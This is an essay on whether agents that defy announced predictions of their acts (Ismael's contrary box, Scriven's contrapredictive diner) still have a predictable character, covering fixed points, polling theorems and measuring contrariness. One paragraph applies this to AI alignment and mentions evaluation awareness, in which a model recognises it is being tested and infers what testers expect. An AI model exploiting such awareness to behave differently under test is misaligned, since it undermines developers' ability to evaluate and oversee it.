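# Whether an Agent That Defies Predictions Has a Predictable Character

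## What a counterpredictive agent is, and what can be predicted about it

A counterpredictive agent is one that, on learning a forecast of what it will do, does something else. It need not be clever or even alive. The philosopher Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and green when given the prediction that it will flash red. Such a device requires no exotic physics, since a short computer program can do the same by outputting 0 when it receives 1 and 1 when it receives 0. Anyone can state the rule the box follows on every trial, even though nobody can correctly tell the box what its next flash will be. It is much less obvious whether this is also true of more complex agents, whose defiance might come from a lasting character.

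The puzzle grew out of an older one about determinism. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the whole future from every force and position in the universe. Contrary agents challenge that idea if the intelligence has to tell them its predictions. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) called such agents "contrapredictive" and argued that under certain conditions nobody can rationally predict their choices. He considered and rejected the objection that we can predict such an agent because it will always do the opposite. David Lewis, Alvin Goldman and others took up the puzzle over the following years, and after a long lull Rummens and Cuypers (2009) returned to it in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*.

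### The response function

Write p for a forecast that the agent learns and f(p) for what the agent then does. The rule f is the agent's response function. A forecast p is a fixed point of f if f(p) = p, which means that it comes true even though the agent has learned it. A system with two possible acts and no randomness in it can have only four response functions:

| Rule | Told "red" | Told "green" | Fixed points |
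|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | green | red | none |
| Compliant | red | green | red and green |
| Always red | red | red | red |
| Always green | green | green | green |

Ismael's box follows the contrary rule. The compliant rule describes what Rummens and Cuypers call a fatalist mechanism, which does whatever it is forecast to do. A forecaster who must announce a forecast to the system can be right only by naming a fixed point, an act the system will perform if told that it will. The contrary rule is the only one of the four without a fixed point. This gives a cleaner definition, on which an agent is counterpredictive over some range of acts if its response function has no fixed point in that range.

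When an agent has more than two possible acts, no single act is the opposite of the predicted one, so defying a forecast means doing something else. An agent with three possible acts can defy each of the three forecasts in two ways, so eight different response functions (2 × 2 × 2) count as counterpredictive. We can therefore know that such an agent is counterpredictive without knowing its response function.

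The response function is also an idealisation for most real agents. The box reacts only to predictions in one format. Ismael imagines a more sophisticated machine that recognises a forecast in any form and either defies it or doesn't, "depending on its other desires on the occasion". This machine still has a response function, but a forecaster has to know the occasion and the machine's other desires to write it down.

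### Forecasts of acts and forecasts of dispositions

An act-level forecast specifies which act the agent will choose, for example that the box will flash green at noon. A disposition-level forecast describes how the agent would respond across a range of circumstances, including forecasts of its acts. For example, the box would flash red if told it will flash green, and green if told it will flash red. A disposition-level forecast is a set of conditionals, most of them about forecasts that nobody will ever make.

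Publishing a disposition-level forecast does not, by itself, falsify it. If someone painted the box's rule on its lid, the rule would still be true. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) contains a close formal parallel. In its toy model, policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the announced probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. No single announced probability is accurate, because few cases follow if it is above one half and many follow otherwise. But the pair of statements "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct and remains so after everyone has read it. This requires that the forecast affect cases only through the policy. If the announcement frightened people into staying at home whatever the government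 did, the pair of statements could fail too.

The painted lid has a similar weak point, because it works only if the lid is not one of the box's inputs. An agent that could read, understand and resent the lid might change its behavior. Such a higher-order contrarian, which also tries to falsify forecasts of its own disposition, is a harder case than the box, and the box example does not show whether its character is predictable.

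### How a forecast reaches the agent

Everything so far concerns announced forecasts, meaning forecasts the agent learns before it acts. A forecast can be announced without being stated. In Scriven's example, an insurance agent looks at a driver's terrible record and immediately turns down his application for collision cover. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurance agent expects him to have another serious accident.

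A sealed forecast is one that the agent neither learns nor works out before it acts. The response function does not cover this case, so a full description of an agent must also include what it does when no forecast reaches it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, which deals with AI systems that only answer questions, includes such an entry for the case where the system in effect declines to answer, and treats it as a no-information baseline. A forecaster who keeps quiet only has to predict this baseline, which may be quite ordinary even for a contrary agent. The essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) imagines a rebel called Bob and a machine that predicts him with 99% accuracy as long as he hasn't seen the prediction. If he sees it, the accuracy collapses. Making the forecast probabilistic doesn't help, because Bob declines to do something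 when told the probability that he will do it is 50% or more, and does it when the stated probability is lower.

The forecaster's position is odd but not contradictory. Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor can hold the correct forecast in its memory and still be unable to reveal it without making it false. A bystander who watches a colleague feed "green" into Ismael's box can likewise easily predict a red flash, provided the bystander's own forecast stays out of the box.

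A third possibility is that the agent works out the forecast for itself, even if the forecaster doesn't reveal it. Scriven imagines telling a man who is undecided about marrying his girlfriend that his choice is already known, without saying what it is. If the man knows what the speaker knows about him, he may be able to reconstruct the forecast and then do otherwise. In the version that interested Scriven most, the agent is given no hint of a forecast, but suspects that one exists and has the same information as the forecaster. According to Rummens, a forecaster who acts on a secret forecast also risks revealing it through their dealings with the agent.

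### Self-defeating forecasts and chance

Many forecasts defeat themselves without anybody trying to defy them. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, traces interest in the subject back to the biblical prophet Jonah, who foretold the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when the inhabitants repented and the city survived. They wanted to live and were not trying to prove Jonah wrong. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which turns out wrong when many drivers follow it and jam the road. Scriven's uninsurable driver may be another example, if he takes more care simply because he would rather not crash.

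Elections are the standard case. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), public odds are most likely to defeat themselves when the favourite's supporters think the result is certain and stay at home, or when the odds alarm the other side into turning out. The paper describes these conditions without measuring an effect, and it acknowledges that existing studies cannot separate the influence of market prices from that of polls and news coverage.

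Social scientists have argued about such forecasts for about a century. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied with a fixed-point theorem. As Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, they treated the outcome as a function R of the published forecast P and showed that if R is continuous and bounded, some forecast satisfies R(P) = P. Suppose, for example, that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% lowers that share by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 60% would then produce a result of 58%, but a pollster who allows for the reaction can publish a forecast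 of about 58.3% and be right.

That result depends on continuity, and Scriven objected that real electorates may lack it. Suppose the candidate has 52% support, but 5% of the electorate desert him as soon as a poll says he will win. Any forecast above 50% then yields 47%, and any forecast of 50% or less yields 52%, so no announced share comes true. Taken as a single system, this electorate is as counterpredictive as the box, yet it may not contain a single contrary voter. Scriven's explanation is that the voters had been wrong about how others would vote and reconsidered once they knew better.

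So the lack of a fixed point can't be what separates contrariness from ordinary self-defeat. A better test is what the agent responds to. A driver who avoids a road because of a forecast that it will be jammed would also avoid it if he were simply told it was jammed, because he uses the forecast only as news about the traffic. A contrary agent responds to the fact that the forecast is about its own action. Even people who like to go against the crowd don't count as contrary by this test. Palacio-Vera's model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do. A significant share of hermits helps forecasters, because a correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is.

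Later results suggest that public forecasting is more feasible than Morgenstern thought. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, however outcomes react to them, even discontinuously. It also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in what happens, so they may be less useful than they sound.

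Being counterpredictive differs from being random. A forecast of a fair coin toss has a one-half chance of being right, whether it is announced or kept secret. The box makes every announced forecast wrong but does nothing to defeat one that a bystander keeps secret. Someone who wants to surprise a forecaster but can't find out the forecast may do best to choose at random, which, as Scriven notes, cuts the forecaster's chance of success to 1/n when there are n options. Even then, the wish to surprise is not itself random.

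### Disposition, value and act

"The agent defied the forecast", "the agent is contrary" and "the agent cares about being contrary" are separate claims that are easy to confuse. The first is about an act, or what the agent does on one occasion; the second is about a disposition, or what it would do if various things happened; and the third is about a value, or something it acts for. Ismael (2016) starts *The Paradox of Predictability* with a person who adopts defiance as a policy. The box is at the other extreme. It has the contrary disposition but no values, and Ismael remarks that it would have to become a good deal more sophisticated before anyone could credit it with "counterpredictive intentions".

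Scriven defined contrariness in terms of the value of surprise, s, which is the amount an agent gains, by its own lights, from an act that falsifies the forecast. Scriven's agent is contrapredictive when s is larger than the gap between its best and worst options, each valued as it would be if correctly forecast. Suppose a diner values fish at 10 and stew at 7, and s is 4. If she is told that she will order fish, she compares 10 with 7 + 4 = 11 and orders stew. If she is told that she will order stew, she orders fish, so any forecast announced to her is false. If s is only 2, a forecast of fish comes true, because she compares 10 with 9. She still enjoys proving people wrong and would defy a forecast of stew, but she is not contrapredictive.

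Scriven's condition is stricter than defiance requires. His inequality guarantees that every unpredicted option beats the predicted one, but one is enough. If the menu also has a pie worth 9, an s of 2 suffices, because the pie (9 + 2 = 11) beats the fish she was told she would order.

If the diner always chooses what is worth most to her, her values determine her response function. Inferring her values from her behaviour is riskier, because a person might defy forecasts for pleasure, to win a bet, or to keep an enemy guessing, and could behave the same way on a given day in each case. Scriven also warns that being contrapredictive is not the same as being countersuggestible (roughly, inclined to do the opposite of what others suggest), though the two overlap.

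The distinction bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend. Some hold that alignment is impossible if nobody can predict what an advanced mind will do. Others reply that developers need to predict only its goals, as long as its acts stay within a safe set, meaning the acts or outcomes that the people responsible find acceptable. A counterpredictive agent looks like the ideal example for this reply, since it defies every announced prediction of its acts while its character seems to stay the same. But goals are values, and developers can observe only acts in tests, from which they infer dispositions. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested, complicates even that inference, because the model may be able to work out what the testers expect.

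## Why no forecast of the act can be both announced and correct

Scriven was most interested in an agent that works out for itself what others expect of it, and his 1965 theorem is about that agent. A much simpler argument covers an agent that hears the forecast announced. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but an early reply to Scriven seriously weakens the theorem without affecting the simpler argument.

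### Scriven's theorem

A predictor has some information about an agent, which can include general laws as well as particular facts, and tries to infer which of two or more options the agent will choose. Scriven sets three conditions:

- The agent chooses rationally, in the sense of maximising its expected utility. It is physically able to take any of the options and has to take one.
- The agent is contrapredictive towards this predictor, so the value of surprise, s, is larger than the gap between its best and worst options.
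- The agent knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything this information implies about its choice before it has to choose.

Scriven concludes, through a proof by contradiction, that the predictor's information implies either a false forecast or no forecast, so nobody can rationally predict the choice from it. The diner from earlier, who prefers fish to stew but cares more about surprising a forecaster, can serve as an example, with a waiter as the predictor.

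1. Suppose the waiter's information implies that she will order fish, and suppose that she really will.
2. The waiter is rational and accepts the information, so he forecasts fish.
3. The diner has the same information and enough time to think, so she works out that he forecasts fish.
4. Surprising him is worth more to her than having fish instead of stew, so she orders stew. This contradicts the supposition that she would order fish.

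The supposition that she will order stew fails in the same way.

The theorem doesn't rule out a waiter correctly guessing "stew" at random, which may well happen, because Scriven is only concerned with forecasts that a predictor has grounds to be confident in. If the waiter's hunches kept coming true, Scriven would count them as part of the waiter's information, and the diner would therefore have them too.

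Psychologists already knew that people can defy a forecast they hear, and a psychologist can avoid this by not announcing the forecast. This doesn't work with the agent in the theorem, because there is no correct forecast to withhold. Scriven thought this made his result more interesting than the familiar problem of announced forecasts. He concluded that psychologists could never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do.

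Apart from luck, a predictor can get round the theorem only by knowing something the agent doesn't realise he knows. Suppose the diner has ordered fish on every previous visit and believes that the waiter knows this and nothing else about her. She infers that he expects fish, so she orders stew. If he also knows that she is contrary, and that she doesn't realise he knows it, he can correctly forecast stew. Scriven advises a predictor with such covert information to save it until there is a lot to gain, because acting on it gives the agent a chance to notice.

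### Can both sides finish calculating?

The step from "the information implies fish" to "the waiter forecasts fish" requires the waiter to finish his calculation, and the next step of the proof requires the diner to finish hers. A year after the theorem appeared, Lewis and Richardson objected in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had given no reason to think both requirements could be met at once.

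The argument starts with the conditions under which the waiter's failure to predict the diner would be significant. If he fails because he is slow or ill-informed, we learn only that this waiter was a poor predictor. So he needs perfect knowledge of the facts and laws, and he must be able to calculate without mistakes and for long enough. The diner needs all of this too, or she can't duplicate his forecast. We can give both of them as much knowledge and accuracy as we like, but the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

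In a simplified version of the problem, the waiter and the diner must each simulate everything the other does and then take one more step to draw a conclusion. If the waiter can do x steps and the diner can do y, he finishes only if x is at least y + 1, and she finishes only if y is at least x + 1. Both conditions can't hold at once. Any diner could be predicted by a waiter with more capacity, and any waiter could be evaded by a diner with more capacity, but no waiter and diner can both succeed against each other.

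The missing assumption, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise, is that some pair of amounts of calculation would let both the predictor and the avoider finish. Without it, the forecast is right if only the predictor finishes, but if the predictor doesn't finish, he has to guess.

Scriven might give the avoider unlimited time. Lewis and Richardson reply that if an unlimited avoider is possible, so is an unlimited predictor. Neither would stop calculating before it finished. If one finished, the other could eventually finish too, which would make the Compatibility Premise true. So if the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

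They say they can find no reason to accept the premise, which by itself might only shift the burden of proof. But they also call Scriven's argument a reductio of the premise, and that seems right for a deterministic world. A flawless calculation from true facts and true laws gives a true answer. If the diner could finish duplicating the waiter's flawless calculation, she would make its answer false. So the diner and the waiter can't both finish, and the premise is false in the case Scriven needs.

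Rummens and Cuypers later found a closely related fault in the proof. Scriven conflates what the information implies, which is a matter of logic, with the act of deducing it, which is a physical event that takes time and equipment. In a deterministic universe, complete information about the past, together with the laws, implies what the diner will order, even though their own limits prevent her and the waiter from both deducing it in time.

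Part of the theorem survives. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any possible predictor there is some possible avoider whom it can't predict. They reject the stronger claim that there is some avoider whom no possible predictor can predict. Scriven clearly wanted the stronger claim, but he defends the word "essential" by comparing his result to Gödel's theorem, which says that certain formal systems still have some unprovable formula however much one strengthens them. That comparison supports only the weaker claim, since a formula that one system can't prove may be provable in the next.

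None of this helps a forecaster who has to announce the forecast. The diner who hears the waiter say "fish" doesn't have to simulate anybody, and Lewis and Richardson grant that she will order something else. They also show that the predictor can't succeed by working out a forecast and then reversing it, because however many times he reverses it, she will defy the one he finally announces.

### The announced forecast

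Rummens and Cuypers reduced the announced case to a few lines. An agent will choose 0 or 1 at some later time; call the choice A. At a definite time before this, the predictor writes a forecast P on a slip of paper. The predictor's task is to make P = A. Now add that the agent learns P, and that whenever it learns P it does the opposite, so that A = not-P. The predictor then has to solve

P = not-P

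and this equation has no solution.

More knowledge or computing power would not let the predictor announce a correct forecast. Suppose we add a rule that a predictor who can't find a solution writes 0 by default. The predictor then writes 0 and the agent chooses 1, as everyone who knows the rule, including the predictor, can work out in advance. Writing 1 instead would not make the forecast correct, because the agent would then choose 0. The obstacle here is announcing the forecast, whereas in Scriven's case someone couldn't finish deriving it. Guessing would not help either, because the agent would also defy an announced guess.

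The definite time matters because without it, a very fast predictor could wait until the agent had no time left to react and then write down the right answer. Rummens and Cuypers point out that against a quick enough agent, this means waiting until almost the moment of the act, which hardly counts as prediction. They also argue that Lewis and Richardson are mistaken because the paradox has nothing to do with speed of calculation. That is true of the version with the slip of paper, but Lewis and Richardson were writing about the version in which the agent has to duplicate the forecast, where the outcome depends entirely on speed and endurance.

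### Fixed points, and why a pollster can sometimes be right

The equation P = not-P is the fixed-point condition, f(p) = p, with the contrary rule substituted for f. A forecaster can correctly announce an agent's act if and only if f has a fixed point. The agent's motives, its intelligence and the source of the forecaster's information matter only through their effect on f.

The contrary agent is also a special case, because most response functions have a fixed point. With two possible acts, only one of the four response functions lacks one. With n possible acts, (n − 1)^n of the n^n response functions lack one. That share is 8/27, or about 30%, for three acts, and it rises towards about 37% as n grows. These figures don't support Rummens and Cuypers's suggestion that the equation will generally have no solution once an act depends on the forecast of it. Real agents' response functions aren't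 drawn at random, but the count is some evidence that dependence on a forecast doesn't make correct announcement impossible unless something also pushes the act away from whatever the forecast names.

Simon's theorem of 1954 concerns the same equation, with a published vote share P and the resulting share R(P) in place of the forecast and the act. If a pollster publishes 0, the result can't be lower than the forecast, and if the pollster publishes 100, it can't be higher. So R(P) − P starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. If R is continuous, the difference has to equal zero somewhere along the way, and the forecast at that point comes true. (Votes come in whole numbers, so no real electorate has a strictly continuous response, but in a large one the rounding hardly matters.)

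Scriven's counterexample works because the difference between the result and the forecast can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. In the electorate described earlier, the result drops from 52% to 47% as the published forecast crosses 50%. A jump alone isn't enough. If only 1% of the electorate desert the candidate, every forecast above 50% produces a result of 51%, so a pollster who publishes 51% is right. Scriven notes that the forecasts all fail only if the group that reacts is at least as large as the majority the candidate would otherwise have had.

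Simon's method can't be applied to Ismael's box, because there is nothing between a red flash and a green one. A forecaster might announce a probability instead. Scriven argues that a contrary agent can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily, because if the predictor concludes that the agent will choose from the first half of its options r% of the time, the agent can choose from that half (100 − r)% of the time. This strategy fails at r = 50, where the agent's response is also 50% and the forecast comes true. Simon's theorem guarantees that some forecast will come true whenever the response is continuous. To falsify every such forecast, the agent needs a response that jumps, like the rebel Bob's switch at 50%. If an agent is contrary only in a smooth, graded way, a forecast of its odds can be both announced and correct, though a forecast of an even split between two options gives little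 information.

Scriven had another reason to think that Simon's theorem does not affect his own. Simon's pollster succeeds because he knows two things the voters don't: how they would have voted without a poll and how they react to one. A contrary voter with enough money could commission the same research and vote to make the forecast wrong. But that one vote would only upset a forecast of the exact count. A pollster who named only the winner would usually still be right.

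### The forecast as one of the causes

Rummens and Cuypers explain why announcing a forecast matters even in a deterministic universe, where existing facts already fix the act, by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. An external predictor stands outside the universe, and its forecasts are not events in that universe. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its forecasts are physical events within it.

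Suppose the initial state of the universe fixes both the embedded predictor's forecast, P, and the agent's act, A. An external predictor who knows that state can make a separate forecast, P*, equal to A, because nothing inside the universe constrains P*. The embedded predictor is correct only if P = A, but the initial state has already fixed both, so they may match, but nothing guarantees it. If the agent learns P and does the opposite, they can't match. The agent can't defy the external predictor in the same way, because P* equals whatever the agent does.

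The labels are a little misleading. Rummens himself later wrote, in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, that nobody has defined very well what an external predictor could do, and that this is probably a good reason to drop the concept. Being outside the system isn't enough for success, either. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a miniature universe made of a row of dominoes, in which the last domino falls unless a heavy block props it up. The predictor stands outside and knows everything about it. But he has to announce his forecast by moving the block: to forecast that the domino will fall he puts the block where it props the domino up, and to forecast that it will stand he puts the block where it gives no support. Every forecast he makes is wrong. The bystander who watches a colleague feed Ismael's box, by contrast, is as embedded as anyone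 and has no trouble. (With more than two lights the bystander does less well, since, as Scriven replied to a similar suggestion, "not the one he predicted" then says very little.)

The predictor's location therefore matters less than whether the forecast influences the act. Ismael traces the problem to the forecast being one of the things that determine the act. Her example is a programmer who has written a short contrary program and tries to predict its output by simulating it. To run the simulation, the programmer needs to know the program's input, but that input is the very prediction the simulation was supposed to produce. If the programmer tries to predict the prediction first, the result changes what they ought to predict, and each correction changes it again. More time or computing power only lets them repeat this cycle more times. Ismael says we can all but ignore the influence of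 our predictions on the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but that this influence is extremely disruptive in social life.

The same dependence can also help the forecaster. Ismael imagines asking an oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "no", a question it can't answer correctly. If we ask instead whether the answer will be "yes", both "yes" and "no" are correct. This second question has two fixed points, whereas the contrary rule has none, so no fact about the world determines which answer the oracle should give. Similarly, any forecast announced to a fully compliant agent will be correct, so the forecaster is really deciding what the agent will do.

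The contrary agent's ability to defy forecasts also depends on facing them one at a time. Scriven notes that an agent with n options can prove at most n − 1 forecasters wrong. If one forecaster tells the box "red" and another tells it "green", one of them will be right whichever color it flashes, but this doesn't help someone who needs to know which forecaster to believe.

### What philosophers have concluded about determinism

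Scriven took his theorem to show that determinism can't mean predictability in principle. He thought that we can find out afterwards what settled a contrary agent's choice, even if we couldn't have known it in advance, and that determinism amounts to this possibility of explanation. Patrick Suppes commented on the argument in 1963, before Scriven had published it, and his remarks appeared as *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964). Rummens and Cuypers cite Suppes in support of the view that the initial conditions fix everything in such a situation, so that it involves no essential unpredictability. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism* (1993), Suppes observed that philosophers don't usually distinguish sharply between a process being deterministic and its being predictable. Much of what seems paradoxical about the puzzle comes from treating the two as the same.

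In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that it is logically impossible for Laplace's intelligence to forecast a working counterpredictive device correctly and have someone feed the device that forecast, but thinks we should still prefer an explanation of why. Dorst's explanation is that laws of nature summarize everything that ever happens rather than produce it. What the device does is then part of what makes the laws what they are, so a predictor whose forecast the device is going to falsify can't already have had the right laws. Dorst acknowledges the drawback that this seems to require a view of time on which facts about the future don't exist yet. Dorst also mentions a precedent for leaving the impossibility unexplained. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, by constructing one that does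 the opposite of whatever the tester predicts, and computability theorists didn't think this needed explaining.

Syrakos thinks this impossibility implies nothing about determinism. The predictor is told to predict something while acting to disprove the prediction, which unsurprisingly can't be done. He compares the task to solving x − 1 = 0, an easy equation, when you must report your answer by adding it to the right-hand side. The equation then becomes x = 1 + (your answer), so no answer you give can equal x.

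Syrakos's deflationary reading seems the most useful for forecasting, and it fits the fixed-point analysis exactly because his altered equation is a response function that always returns one more than it receives. But the impossibility can still matter even if it is trivial. Syrakos's predictor fails because of an arbitrary reporting rule and could ask for a different one, whereas Scriven's insurance agent has to accept or refuse the driver, and either decision reveals what the agent expects.

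### Where the response function comes from

All of these arguments start with a response function and work out its consequences. Scriven puts the contrary motive into his conditions, Rummens and Cuypers put it into an equation, and the programmer can read it in the code. With a person, somebody has to discover the response function, and a single occasion reveals very little of it. If the waiter says "fish" and the diner orders stew, he never learns what she would have done had he said "stew", so he can't tell whether she is contrary or wanted stew all along.

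Scriven proposed an experiment that partly deals with this. A predictor guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. One success proves little, since an all-knowing psychologist might have announced the opposite, and perhaps Scriven couldn't have defied that. So they repeat the trial. The chance that none of the guesses matched what the psychologist would have announced is one in four after two rounds and below one in a thousand after ten. Scriven concluded that he could defy whatever anyone announced.

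The experiment is good evidence about Scriven during the ten rounds. It applies to an eleventh only if he is still playing and still cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about anything else he might gain by turning his head. Likewise, if the diner comes to care little enough about surprise while she is reading the menu, an announcement that she will order fish comes true. The proof that no announced forecast of an agent's act can be correct assumes that we know the agent's response function and that it stays the same until the agent acts. In the diner's case, the proof is still valid but no longer applies. Anyone who uses it to say that the diner will defy the waiter tonight has therefore already made a forecast about her character.

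## How much the contrary disposition tells about the act

We can know that the diner will defy the waiter without knowing what she will order. Scriven made this point in reply to the objection that a contrary agent will always do the opposite. When the agent has many options, we learn almost nothing about what it will do from knowing the one it won't take. This is true if we know only that the agent is contrary. But we usually know something about what else it wants, and that can help us predict its choice much more.

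### Ruling out one act

Suppose an agent has n possible acts and we start out thinking them equally likely. Someone announces a forecast, and all we know about the agent is that it will do something else. That leaves n − 1 acts. The usual measure of what we have learned is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the possibilities have shrunk:

information gained = log₂(n / (n − 1)) bits

We learn one bit from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. We need log₂(n) bits to identify one act among n equally likely ones.

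| Number of acts | Bits gained from "not the announced one" | Bits needed to name the act | Chance that our best guess is now right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.64 | 1% |

Ismael's box belongs in the first row, which makes it a misleading model for most agents. With two lights, predicting that it will do the opposite of green is the same as predicting that it will flash red. With a hundred lights, learning that the box is contrary raises our confidence that it won't flash the announced color from 99% to 100%. Scriven makes a similar point about forecasts in general. We can be very confident that an agent with many options won't pick the last one on the list, but only because that forecast rules out so little.

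The formula assumes that the acts start out equally likely. If the announced act had probability p to begin with, ruling it out gives −log₂(1 − p) bits. This gain is large when the act was likely, but we can still end up worse at predicting what the agent will do. For example, if a customer orders the same dish nine nights in ten and otherwise picks evenly among 99 others, a waiter who keeps quiet can forecast her order with 90% accuracy. If he announces that forecast and she is contrary, she will order one of the other 99 dishes. Knowing this gives us 3.3 bits, but our best guess at her order now has only about a 1% chance of being right.

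Having more options also makes finding out the forecast less important to the agent. Scriven calculates that an agent with n options who works out the forecast gains s/n over one who chooses at random, where s is the value of surprise. A random choice already surprises the forecaster (n − 1)/n of the time. With s = 7, finding out the forecast is worth 3.5 to an agent with two options but only 0.07 to an agent with a hundred.

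Even the prediction that the agent won't take the announced option can be wrong. Scriven adds that if a predictor picks an option without any grounds, the agent may take it, because it knows the predictor can't be sure of the prediction. The arithmetic above applies to agents like the box, which defy whatever anyone announces.

### Adding the agent's other values

Suppose the restaurant adds a salad, which the diner values at 4. She still values fish at 10 and stew at 7. Her value of surprise is 7, meaning that a dish the waiter has not named is worth 7 extra to her. This is more than the gap of 6 between her best and worst dishes, so she meets Scriven's definition of a contrapredictive agent.

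| The waiter announces | Fish is worth | Stew is worth | Salad is worth | She orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 14 | 11 | Stew |
| Stew | 17 | 7 | 11 | Fish |
| Salad | 17 | 14 | 4 | Fish |

She orders stew if the waiter says "fish" and fish if he says anything else, so she never orders the salad. If we started with no idea which of the three dishes she would have, her contrariness alone would give us 0.58 of the 1.58 bits we need, and her ranking of the dishes would supply the remaining bit. Someone who knew only the ranking would forecast fish every time and be wrong whenever the waiter said "fish".

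Knowing her values helps even more when the menu is longer. As long as surprising the waiter is worth the same amount, s, whichever dish she chooses, she orders her favorite unless he has named it. If he has, she orders her second favorite, provided that s is larger than the gap in value between the two. Even with a hundred dishes, we would need to know only her top two and whether s exceeds that gap.

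So Scriven's reply about many options is correct, but it describes an unusual state of knowledge. Anyone who has established that an agent meets Scriven's definition of contrariness presumably knows something about how much the agent values its options, and may well know which ones it likes best.

This result depends partly on the assumption that every surprise is worth the same, but Scriven allows the value to vary from option to option. If the diner would particularly enjoy seeing the waiter's face when she ordered salad, and valued that surprise at 11, then on hearing "fish" she would order salad (4 + 11 = 15) rather than stew (14).

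Her orders from this menu reveal only whether s, the strength of her contrariness, is above or below 3, the gap between fish and stew. An s of 2 is too weak to make her defy a forecast of fish, and every value above 3 produces the same orders as 7.

The waiter could measure s more finely by adding a glass of wine that makes the fish worth k more to her, and then telling her she will order the fish. She compares 10 + k with 7 + s. If she keeps defying him until k reaches 4, s must be 7. This treats contrariness like any other preference, with a strength we can measure by what she will give up for it. It works only if she doesn't regard the wine as another move in the waiter's game.

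### Who can use this knowledge

The waiter can't use any of this to announce a correct prediction, but a friend of the diner who overhears the waiter say "fish" can use it to predict correctly that the diner will choose stew.

*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013), an essay on physics and free will, defines prediction in a way that puts the predictor in the friend's position. The predictor first studies a system, such as a person, for as long as it needs. It must then produce a function that takes everything the system will later see and hear and returns a probability for each thing the system might do. The predictor also gets a live copy of those inputs. This is a very demanding disposition-level forecast, and forecasts that other people announce to the system are among the inputs.

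Aaronson scores the function by how far its probabilities are from the true ones, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. If the friend gives fish a 60% chance and stew 40% when the true chances are 50% each, the error is 0.1. The function has to be accurate only for the inputs that arrive. If nobody tells the diner that she will order salad, the friend can be quite wrong about how she would respond to that and still pass. Aaronson mentions a stricter version that requires accuracy for every possible input. A friend who met it would come closer to knowing her disposition, but the friend's record of successful forecasts would test only the looser version.

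Scriven considered the objection that a third person watching the predictor and the agent could predict everything that happens by combining the agent's contrariness with what the predictor is going to say. He replied that this method fails if the agent also wants to surprise the third person and knows what that person knows.

In the diner's case, the waiter has said "fish", and the diner knows that her friend therefore expects stew. Suppose that surprising the friend is worth another 7 to her. Stew would surprise only the waiter and is worth 7 + 7 = 14. Fish would surprise only the friend and is worth 10 + 7 = 17. Salad would surprise them both and is worth 4 + 7 + 7 = 18, so she orders the salad, which she would never do with the waiter as her only audience. If the friend anticipates the salad and the diner realizes it, the diner goes back to stew.

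An agent is contrary toward particular forecasters, as Scriven's definition makes explicit. The friend predicts the diner's order well only while the diner doesn't care about surprising her or doesn't know what she expects. If the menu had only two dishes, the diner would have to decide whom she would rather surprise.

The waiter can put himself in the friend's position by keeping his forecast to himself. Aaronson argues that the impossibility of telling people their own future choices is less important than it seems, because a predictor can show afterwards that she knew. Alice could put her forecast of Bob's choice in a sealed envelope for him to open later. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled message that Bob can't read until Alice gives him the key and that she can't alter in the meantime. If she could do this reliably, Aaronson thinks, Bob's view of himself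 would probably change as radically as if he had known the forecasts in advance.

A sealed forecast of the diner's order is easy to get right if she doesn't know about it, because she orders fish, her favorite. If she sees the envelope on the table and knows it contains a forecast, her order depends on what she thinks is inside. Suppose she gives probability q₁ to "fish" and q₂ to "stew". Fish is worth 10 to her, stew is worth 7, and proving the forecast wrong adds 7, so the expected value of ordering fish is 10 + 7(1 − q₁) and that of ordering stew is 7 + 7(1 − q₂). Stew is worth more only if q₁ exceeds q₂ by more than 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If she is 90% sure that the forecast is "fish", she orders stew, and a waiter who knows how sure she is can write "stew" and be right.

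She won't choose the salad, whatever she believes about the envelope. She would prefer salad to fish only if she were more than 6/7 sure that the forecast was fish, and salad to stew only if she were more than 3/7 sure that it was stew. She can't meet both conditions, because those probabilities add up to more than 1.

Sealing the forecast removes the contradiction, but the waiter then has to predict what the diner thinks he forecast. That may be easy if she has never thought about him, but very hard if she has thought about him a lot.

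### Steering by announcement

A waiter who knows the diner's response function and doesn't mind being wrong can influence what she eats. He can get her to order the stew by predicting fish, or the fish by predicting stew, but he can't get her to order the salad by predicting any single dish.

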